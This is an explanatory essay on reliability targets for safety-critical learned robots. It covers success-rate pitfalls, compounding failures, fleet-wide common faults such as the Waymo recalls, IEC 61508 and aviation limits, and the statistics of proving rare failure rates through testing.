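# Why a 99% success rate is not enough for safety-critical robots: rare failures, uncertainty estimates and the reliability of deep learning

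## What success rates and failure rates measure

A robot arm on a car assembly line picks up sheet-metal parts and sets them on a fixture for welding. In a trial, it places 99 of 100 parts correctly. Its success rate, the share of attempts at a defined task that meet a defined criterion, is 99%, and its failure rate is 1 per 100 attempts. Success rate is the usual measure in research on robots that learn their skills. It is a sensible starting point, but it does not settle whether the arm is fit to work beside people. The 99% figure does not show which parts and lighting the trial covered, or what the testers accepted as correct. It also does not show how serious the failure was. The part may have landed a centimetre off its mark, or it may have hit someone. Nor does the figure show how often the arm does the job, which could be a hundred times a year or a hundred times in a morning.

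Those gaps matter most in a safety-critical system, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as one whose failure can harm people, property or the environment. Airliners and nuclear reactors are the classic cases, but a robot strong enough to hurt the person next to it also fits the definition.

*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot maker Figure's account of an eleven-month deployment, gives the company's targets for a humanoid robot that loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant. Figure wanted more than 99% success per shift, and counted a success only when the robot loaded all three parts of a work cycle correctly. It separately tracked the time per cycle and the number of times a person had to pause or reset the robot, which it called interventions and aimed to keep at zero per shift. A shift could therefore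 meet the 99% target even if a person had to step in several times, and none of these three measures tracks harm.

### What the testers counted, and where

Many papers on robot learning report a success rate without defining success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then moved the cup around above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Two of the three called the run a failure and the third a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed criterion before testing starts, covering what happens to the cup. Even a written criterion leaves things out. In the same group's sample report on a robot that puts an energy bar on a tray, collisions with other objects did not count as failures.

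A success rate also depends on when success is checked. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robots that learn by trial and error, counts a run as a success if the success condition holds at any moment during it, so a robot that pushes a block into the target area and out the other side has succeeded.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, use the term "unsafe success" for a run that reaches its goal and does damage on the way. Their example is a robot with instructions to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is resting on the can. The robot takes the can, the bottle falls, the can reaches the plate, and the checking program records a success. They therefore split the measure in two:

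success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

An arm with a 99% success rate could have caused damage in any share of its successful runs. Even when nothing is damaged, robots can differ in how well they do the job. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) notes that similar success rates can go with large differences in the quality of execution.

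A success rate also depends on which situations are tested. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold a T-shirt five times from each of five starting conditions, and it succeeded in 72% of the 25 runs. It never failed from three of the conditions, but succeeded in only 3 of the 10 runs from the other two. The same robot and software would therefore have scored 100% if tested only from the first three conditions, and 30% if tested only from the other two. A success rate is an average over the situations tested, so it applies to a factory or a street only to the extent that the mix of situations there is similar.

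### Units, nines and exposure

A failure rate needs a unit. For the arm, the natural unit is the attempt. Driving does not divide neatly into attempts, so people count failures per mile, and for a machine that runs continuously they count failures per hour. A rate per attempt also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose the arm places three parts per cycle, and in 1 of every 100 cycles it misplaces one part. It then fails once per 100 attempts if an attempt is a whole cycle, or once per 300 if an attempt is the placing of a single part.

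Figure's totals show how to get from attempts to hours. The company reports more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running, which comes to roughly 24 cycles an hour. A robot that failed in 1% of cycles at that pace would fail about once every four hours. (The 1% here is an assumption for the sake of the sum. Figure's account gives a target and no measured rate.)

Exposure is the number of attempts, hours or miles over which failures can occur. Multiplying it by the failure rate gives the expected number of failures. A blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices gives the example of a safety device that fails one time in ten when it is needed. If it is needed once a year, it lets a hazardous event through about once in ten years, which sounds tolerable, but if it is needed once an hour, this happens about once per shift.

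Useful failure rates span many powers of ten, so engineers often count them in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress there to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a "march of nines". He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and that every further nine takes the same amount of work. This is an engineer's rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and Karpathy was unsure whether his five years at Tesla had covered two nines or three.

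Industrial safety engineers have had to settle the question of units formally. The standard IEC 61508 applies to electronic and programmable equipment with a safety function, such as an emergency stop. It has four safety integrity levels, with one scale for equipment that acts only on rare demands and another for equipment in frequent or continuous use. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces both:

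| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least strict) | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 (strictest) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

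On the per-demand scale, a 99% success rate is at the upper limit of the standard's lowest level. The comparison with the arm is loose, because the standard's figures cover only dangerous failures of equipment meant to prevent harm, while the arm's 1% failure rate includes every part that landed slightly crooked.

### Severity

Severity is how much harm a failure does. *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function* (Iddir, 2015) describes the two broad classes of failure in IEC 61508. A dangerous failure can put the system in a dangerous state or stop it from doing its protective job, and a safe failure can do neither. A similar distinction works for robots. If an arm drops a part, the line stops for a minute while somebody picks it up, but if the arm swings into that person, it injures them. Two arms can both have a 99% success rate even if one arm's failures only interrupt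 work and some of the other's injure people.

Even dangerous failures vary widely in severity, which a yes-or-no check does not record. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, give the example of a 200-newton limit on contact force, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram load. A simple count of violations treats a 201-newton contact and a 500-newton impact alike. They instead score how far the worst violation exceeded the limit.

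Safety engineers combine frequency and severity into risk. In the simplest version they multiply, and add up over the situations the robot will meet:

expected harm = sum over situations of (exposure × rate of harmful events × average severity)

The middle term differs from the task's failure rate. It includes the falling bottle, even though that run succeeded, and probably excludes the crooked part. A low rate of harm doesn't prove that a robot is good either. Luo and colleagues point out that a robot can break few safety rules by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the risky part of the job. An evaluation therefore needs both the success rate and the rate of harm.

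### How a learned robot works

A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. A learned robot works out its movements from what its sensors pick up. Cameras supply images, and sensors in the joints supply the arm's own position. A function called the policy turns these observations into actions. The policy is usually a deep network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

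π(Aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is what the robot observes at time t (the images, an instruction in words and the state of its joints) and Aₜ is a short series of actions to carry out next. The robot performs the series, observes again and repeats the step, often several times a second.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a network trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions. They do this because the robot may then recognise a stapler, or understand "put it next to the mug", even if its robot training included neither. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for systems that generate control commands themselves, which excludes those that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

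The usual way to teach such a policy is by demonstration. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and a training program adjusts the network's numbers until its output comes close to what the person did. The program works to reduce a loss, a measure of error, averaged over all n training examples:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

Averaging gives rare hazards little weight in training. If a human hand appears in the workspace in 1 of 10,000 examples, that example has one ten-thousandth of the weight, and the network can handle it badly with little effect on the average error. There is also no written rule about hands, since the training examples are a learned component's only specification, as the National Academies observe. Training by trial and error has a similar bias, because the program typically maximises the average reward.

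Some networks give each output a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. Networks that label images normally do this, with outputs such as "person, 0.97", but a robot policy may not. Some VLAs represent actions as a string of symbols, much as a language model represents words, and produce a probability for each symbol. According to Kadam and Parsa, leading systems now default to starting from random noise and turning it into a smooth movement in a few steps. This method produces no confidence score unless the designers add one. Even when a network does provide scores, they may be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the outputs are right.

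A policy learns from one set of situations and operates in another. The difference between the two, called distribution shift, can be too small for a person to notice. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding robot before and after their laboratory was reorganised. From the same four starting conditions, the same policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the change and 0 of 8 after it. They suspected distribution shift, which they caught only because they had recorded the starting conditions the first time. Skill on the original task does not protect a policy from this problem. The National Academies cite a learned racing drone that beat a Swiss champion by half a second, but also human champions who easily outflew such drones after the track changed slightly.

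### Averages and worst cases

Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods, and an average over a fixed set of tasks gives each method one number. A rough average also takes few runs to estimate. The evaluations in *SOLE-R1* typically use 20 runs per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot, and a score of 99% is impossible with 10 runs. Such small samples can give a rough average but very little information about rare events.

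A safety engineer wants to know how a robot performs in the worst situations it is supposed to handle. Suppose a robot arm works alone in 99 of every 100 cycles and has a person within reach in the other one. If it never fails when alone and always fails when the person is there, its success rate is 99%. Its worst-case success rate across the two situations is zero, and it occurs when a failure can injure somebody. An arm that failed in 1% of cycles whether or not a person was nearby would have the same average success rate but be much safer.

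Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that machine learning has generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineering has focused on the worst case in high-risk areas. In the same article, the engineer George Pappas says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97%, but a safety-critical system should have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, equivalent to a success rate of 99.9999999%.

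The direction of that comparison is right, but the size of the gap is hard to judge because machine learning accuracies of 95 or 97% are typically per image, while the 10⁻⁹ in IEC 61508 is a rate per hour. A camera system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour, which widens the gap. But most single-image errors do no harm, because the next image corrects them or the machine was not about to act on them, and this narrows the gap.

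Strictly speaking, no one can test for the worst case, because there is always another situation to try. Safety engineers have traditionally restricted where and how a machine may operate, with a fence around the arm or a speed limit when someone is near, until there are few enough situations to work through. Machine learning researchers, as Pappas notes, want models that work across all environments. A robot in a home or on open streets can meet too many situations to work through in this way. It faces a heavy tail, meaning many kinds of event that are each rare but together fairly common, and some of its worst cases will be situations no tester has thought of.

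## How a one per cent failure rate adds up

Most robot jobs consist of many steps. To load a dishwasher, a robot has to reach for each plate, grip it, carry it over and set it in a slot, and 25 plates make 100 steps. If the steps succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance of getting through all of them is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

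If a robot has a 99% chance of success at each step and failures are independent, it has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without a failure and a 37% chance of completing 100. By the 69th step, it is more likely than not to have failed at least once.

| Success rate per step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
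| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a job is ten times as long, the failure rate per step must be about ten times lower to keep the same overall success rate. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step, or one failure in 10,000. As long as failures are rare over the whole job, the overall failure rate is roughly the failure rate per step multiplied by the number of steps.

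On a real robot the steps are often not independent, and then a 99% success rate at each of 100 steps can mean anything from a 0 to a 99% chance of completing them all. The chance is 99% if all the failures fall in the same runs, for example because glare from a window blinds the camera in one run out of 100 and ruins every step of that run. It is 0 if every run contains exactly one failed step, with the failures spread evenly over the 100 steps. Real robots fall between these extremes. A plate gripped off-centre is harder to set down, so success rates measured step by step from a clean start can be too optimistic. A robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again, however, can succeed more often than pⁿ. The formula is therefore a first estimate, and a trial of the whole job is better evidence.

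### Shifts and fleets

Even short jobs produce many failures if a robot does them often enough. Suppose a warehouse arm makes 600 picks an hour with a 99% success rate. On average, it fails six times an hour, or 48 times in an eight-hour shift. A fleet of 1,000 such arms averages 48,000 failures per shift. Expected numbers of failures add up this way even when the failures have a common cause and so aren't independent.

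If a worker needs two minutes to clear each failure, one worker can keep about five arms running, so the fleet needs 200 workers. At a 99.9% success rate, it needs 20. The whole fleet makes 4.8 million picks per shift, so getting below one failure per shift would require a failure rate of about 1 in 5 million, or a success rate between 99.9999% and 99.99999%.

Multiplying the number of failures by the average harm per failure gives the expected harm. Suppose a typical failure wastes a dollar's worth of time, and 1 failure in 100,000 injures a worker. The fleet then loses about $48,000 per shift and injures somebody roughly every second shift. If the engineers eliminate nine-tenths of the failures, but none of the ones that injure workers, the success rate rises to 99.9% and the number of injuries stays the same.

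A single average for harm is also crude, because the same event can end in very different ways. In *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) gives the example of a washing machine door that opens while the drum is turning, which may spill water on the floor or crush somebody's fingers.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, describes the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, which rates a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and its controllability, meaning how easily someone can still prevent the harm. Only a hazard with the worst rating on all three gets the strictest safety level. Lohn points out that automation pushes ratings up, because a driver who has stopped paying attention cannot step in.

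### One flaw in every machine

The robots in a fleet usually run the same software, so their failures are not independent. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery robots has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. On average, ten break down per day. If the breakdowns are independent, the number on most days is between 4 and 16. If one shared flaw causes all of them, all 1,000 robots stop on about one day in 100, and none stop on the other days. The average is the same, but a repair crew can collect ten robots in a day, while 1,000 stalled robots could block pavements all over a city. Estimating the harm per failure from isolated breakdowns therefore leaves out the extra harm when many robots fail at once.

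Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled almost its entire fleet in June 2026 over one software fault of this kind. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said all the recalled cars had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

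*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

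Any car in the fleet was liable to make the same mistake when it came to a closed work zone. There were only thirteen known cases among nearly 3,900 cars, but most cars do not come across a closed work zone on most days.

Human drivers make mistakes at work zones too, but they don't all make the same one. Lohn notes that this diversity gives some protection against a failure of the whole fleet, but also that it is impractical to test every human operator in depth. With identical machines, testers can examine one copy at length and apply what they learn to all the others, and a software repair can fix the entire fleet.

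Shared flaws also weaken backups. If two detectors each miss a person once in 1,000 times and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million times. If both run the same network on the same image, both will miss the person once in 1,000 times. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, warns that failures assumed to be independent may not be independent in practice. It calls for studies of common causes, such as fires, bird strikes and mistakes in specification, design and maintenance.

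### Targets in other fields

The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 apply to individual safety functions, not to whole machines. Lundteigen adds that the per-demand scale is only for functions needed less than once a year on average. The warehouse arm makes 600 picks an hour, so if picking counted as a safety function, it would have to use the hourly scale, whose lowest level, level 1, allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The arm fails six times an hour and one failure in 100,000 injures somebody, so it causes about one injury every 17,000 hours, six times the rate that level 1 allows.

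A lower failure rate would not be enough to pass either, because the levels also come with rules for how engineers design and check the software. According to Lundteigen, the current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence. One reason she gives is that engineers cannot review and check a trained system's code as they would a conventional program's. In 2024, standards bodies published a document on possible ways forward, and they are working to turn it into a formal standard.

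Aviation has the best-known figure, one in a billion flight hours. It is easy to mistake this for the permitted rate of crashes. In fact it is the limit for each separate "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a way for the aircraft's systems to fail that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA traces the number to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s:

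1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. The regulator put roughly a tenth of them down to the aircraft's systems, and so wanted fewer than one systems accident per 10 million hours.
3. Checking the combined probability of every hazard proved impractical. The regulator assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours.

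The nine nines therefore come from a rough accident rate, a rough share and a round number of failure conditions. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it says the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. By that reasoning, an aircraft maker could not let one network's mistake bring down the aircraft, even if the network's error rate were one in a billion. The limits are looser for less severe failure conditions, and there is no limit for failures that don't affect safety.

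Roads have no such target, but we do have records of how safely people drive. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10.

This rate has to be converted into hours to compare it with the other figures. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) found that drivers covered an average of 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024, which is about 31 miles an hour. At that speed, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.2 million hours of driving, or more than 8,000 years of driving for the average hour a day.

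| Figure | What it applies to | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | Dangerous failures of one safety function | At most 1 per 100,000 hours |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | Dangerous failures of one safety function | At most 1 per 100 million hours |
| Aviation, hazardous | Each system failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people | About 1 per 10 million flight hours |
| Aviation, catastrophic | Each system failure that could kill several people | About 1 per billion flight hours |
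| US roads, first half of 2026 | All deaths, whatever the cause | 1 per 3.2 million driving hours |

The road rate is about 300 times the aviation limit, but that doesn't make driving 300 times as dangerous as flying. The road figure includes deaths from drunkenness, speeding, bad weather and burst tyres, while the aviation figure covers one kind of fault in one aircraft's systems. The whole-aircraft rate the British regulator started from, one severe accident per million hours, is more comparable to the road figure, although one air accident can kill hundreds of people.

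### Do human drivers have ten nines?

In 2022 Alyssa Vance roughly estimated human drivers' reliability in the terms machine learning researchers use. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is a success rate of 99.99999999%, or ten nines. Vance compared this with about 99.9% for the best networks at reading handwritten digits, and 99.997% for a text-generating system whose developers were working on worst-case performance. On these numbers, people are around 100,000 times more reliable than a very good network. Vance expected people to dispute the details, but was confident that the gap would remain many powers of ten however it was calculated.

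The first weak point is the figure of 100 decisions per mile, which is a guess, although the death rate per mile is measured. At 31 miles an hour, 100 decisions per mile is a little less than one per second. If every image from a camera running at ten images a second counts as a decision, there are about 1,200 decisions per mile, and one in 120 billion is fatal. If only manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes count, and there are two per mile, one in 200 million is fatal. These rates differ by a factor of almost 600 for the same drivers on the same roads. Comparing rates per mile or per hour avoids the problem.

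The estimate's other, more serious weakness is that it compares deaths with mistakes of every kind, which may explain much of the gap. Most driving errors harm nobody. A driver who drifts out of the lane usually drifts back, or another driver makes room, and when cars do collide, seat belts and airbags often save the people inside. Suppose that one error in a million is fatal, an invented figure but one that doesn't seem absurd. One fatal decision in 10 billion would then mean one error in 10,000 decisions, or one every 100 miles. That is a success rate of 99.99%, about the same as that of the networks in Vance's comparison.

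The estimate is sound as a statement about outcomes. Drivers, cars, roads and other road users together produce very few deaths per mile, and a driverless car has to match that combined result. This does not mean that every network inside the car must be 99.99999999% reliable.

### The 2020 brittleness study

Lohn, then at Georgetown University, made the comparison more formally in 2020, using safety integrity levels from several industries. The best image classifiers of the time put the right label first for under 90% of test photographs, and had it among their top five guesses for somewhat under 99%. Both failure rates are above 1 in 100 per image, which is the lowest safety level on the per-demand scale.

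The hourly comparison was much worse. Even aviation's loosest level allows only one failure per 1,000 hours. To meet it, a classifier would have to wait more than 10 hours between images by the top-five measure, and more than 100 hours by the stricter one. To process ten images a second at that level, it would need an accuracy of 99.999997%. The lowest level for cars is a thousand times stricter. Lohn concluded that AI's main problem in safety-critical work was poor reliability, more than any difficulty in testing it.

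The calculation counts every wrong label as a failure of the whole machine, so it confuses errors with harm, as Vance's estimate does. Lohn anticipates part of this objection, noting that image classifiers already did better than people on this test and that over a century engineers have made critical systems reasonably reliable even though the people in them make mistakes. He adds that the levels apply to systems, which can be more reliable than their parts. The accuracy figures are six years old and do not measure current networks, but the conversion from errors per image to errors per hour is still the same.

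Lohn disputes both parts of the common view, referred to in the study's title, that networks work well in the conditions they were trained for and break down outside them. He argues that error rates were too high for critical systems even in familiar conditions. To test whether networks break down in unfamiliar ones, he degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, at ten strengths each. He then ran five standard networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though in some cases it dropped quickly. Many small blocked-out patches, similar to falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area.

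Lohn did not show the degraded photographs to people, so his experiment can't establish whether networks are more brittle than humans. For speech, he had figures for both. The recognition system Deep Speech 2 got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of recordings of people reading news text aloud, against 5.0% for human listeners. With real background noise, it got 21.6% wrong and the humans 11.8%. The system got worse faster than the people did, but it still got most words right. These tests are fairly mild, though, because blur and background noise make familiar things harder to recognise, while a robot on a street will also meet things that were never in its training data.

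### Where 99% is enough

For many jobs, 99% is plenty. Suppose a successful pick earns a warehouse ten cents and a failed one costs it a dollar. The arm breaks even when

success rate = cost of a failure / (cost of a failure + gain from a success)

which is 91% here, so at 99% the arm makes good money. If a failure cost $1,000, the arm would need 99.99% just to break even. As each further nine takes more engineering work, a company whose robots sort parcels behind a fence may sensibly stop at two.

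A 99% success rate can be good in a safety device that adds to other protection. For example, a camera system might stop a robot arm for 99 of every 100 people who get past the fence around it. If the camera system's failures are unrelated to the reasons people get past the fence, it cuts dangerous encounters a hundredfold. The same system would be poor protection on its own in a busy warehouse.

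There is also a good argument against demanding perfection. Lundteigen quotes the standard definition of safety, "freedom from unacceptable risk", and notes that risk can never be zero. Human drivers also kill people. If driverless cars had driven all of America's miles in the first half of 2026 at half the human death rate, about 8,400 people would have died. Keeping the cars off the road until they killed nobody would have meant about 8,400 more deaths.

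This argument depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. The average death rate includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a car that beats the average may still be more dangerous than a sober, careful person. It may also kill different people, such as more pedestrians and fewer drunk drivers. But even a fair human standard is far stricter than a 99% success rate. At the human rate of one death per 3.2 million hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would go about ten months between deaths on average. Half a year without a death would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet was as safe as human drivers.

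## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A robot that gets through 20 trials without a failure has a measured failure rate of zero. Its true failure rate is probably higher, and testers can work out how much higher it could plausibly be. If the robot fails in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot with a high failure rate is unlikely to produce a long clean record. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so

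95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. After 20 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 15% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 14%. A robot that never failed in 20 trials could therefore still fail about one time in seven.

| Trials in a row without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
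| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

A robot needs 299 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 99%. The warehouse arm that makes 600 picks an hour could do that in half an hour, but it would have to run day and night for almost seven months to make 3 million picks.

Each failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to show a 99% success rate, to 473 with one failure and 628 with two. The assembly-line arm that placed 99 of 100 parts correctly could have a true failure rate of up to 4.7%. A good robot can also fail the test through bad luck. One with a true success rate of 99.9% has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

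These numbers assume that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the robot will meet and that the robot stays the same throughout. Three hundred picks of the same box in the same light aren't 300 independent trials, since whatever made the first pick succeed probably made the rest succeed too.

### Miles needed to match human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one trial, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

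Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. People suffered 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate that low.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. It also shows only that the cars are at least as safe as people. Showing that they are safer takes many more miles, unless they are very much safer. If h is the human death rate per mile and r is the car's, Kalra and Paddock calculate

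miles needed = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning that a car with the assumed improvement has an 80% chance of passing. Showing that a car's death rate is 20% below the human one takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. Without the 0.842 it takes 5 billion miles, but a car that much safer would then fail half the time. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

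Because of the same squared term, a car that is far safer than human drivers needs fewer test miles to show it. The formula is unreliable when the expected number of deaths is small, but a direct calculation with the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, gives about 580 million miles for a car that cuts deaths by 80%. A large commercial fleet can drive that far.

Kalra and Paddock point out that even their figures are optimistic, since they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because cars got safer. They conclude that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before selling cars, and need other kinds of evidence as well.

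### Why debugging doesn't close the gap

Aviation engineers had run into this problem more than twenty years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. To see one failure, engineers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Estimating the failure rate well takes more than one failure, and the equipment is so expensive that tests rarely use more than ten copies.

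But engineers usually fix faults as they find them during testing, so the program improves. Butler and Finelli used data from six test programs to estimate how long it would take to reach the target this way. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

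Testing faster than real time is possible only when a system receives inputs less often than engineers can test them. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can simulate centuries of use in a few days. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed save no time. Robot policies have the same problem because they often act several times a second, and a physical robot cannot move faster in a test than in normal use.

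Debugging also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time between failures, and after 130 it was 70 times. Each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing than the one before. They argue that this happens because testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving many faults that each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

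How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the money available and what else is known about the system, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They reject the idea, for which these two papers are often cited, that software cannot be verified beyond a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Ordinary testing can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 trials (see the table), but testing alone cannot demonstrate a rate of one in a billion per hour, and nobody has yet found a way round that.

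### Letting other evidence count

The rule of three doesn't account for anything learned before the test. A car with carefully checked emergency brakes needs the same 275 million miles as an amateur's home-built car. Bayesian statistics can take the earlier evidence into account. An assessor starts with a probability that the car is safe enough, called the prior, and updates it as miles accumulate.

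A Bayesian 95% also means something different from the 95% in the RAND calculation. In the RAND calculation, it means that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the car meets the limit, given the record and the prior.

A prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, but no one has evidence for that much detail. With few or no deaths in the data, the details that an assessor makes up can decide the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most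 pessimistic conclusion.

For a car with no deaths so far, the pessimistic prior has just two possibilities. The car has a 90% probability of being exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10% probability of being very slightly worse. The odds in favour of the safe car are therefore 9 to 1. To be 95% sure that the car is safer than human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double them. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a car as deadly as human drivers would get that far without a death only 47% of the time, while the safe car would almost always do so.

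So strong prior evidence cuts the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the prior evidence is weak and the assessor is only 10% sure that the car is 100 times safer, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

The method requires a great deal of driving once people have died. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues need 79 billion miles, while standard methods need 5 billion. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal, however far the car drives. If an assessor only has prior evidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, they can never conclude that it is 200 times safer.

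The hard question is then how to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can check by conventional means. But they also need a record of how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be safe, and few such records exist for learned driving systems. In an earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues call the problem of justifying a strong enough prior unsolved. The mathematics does at least make the assumption explicit, so people can argue about whether 90% is reasonable.

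### What a software update does to the evidence

A company that spends years driving hundreds of millions of miles will change its software many times. Its total mileage therefore covers many different versions, and only the most recent miles were driven by the current one.

How much the older miles count depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues work out an example in which the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed:

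| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

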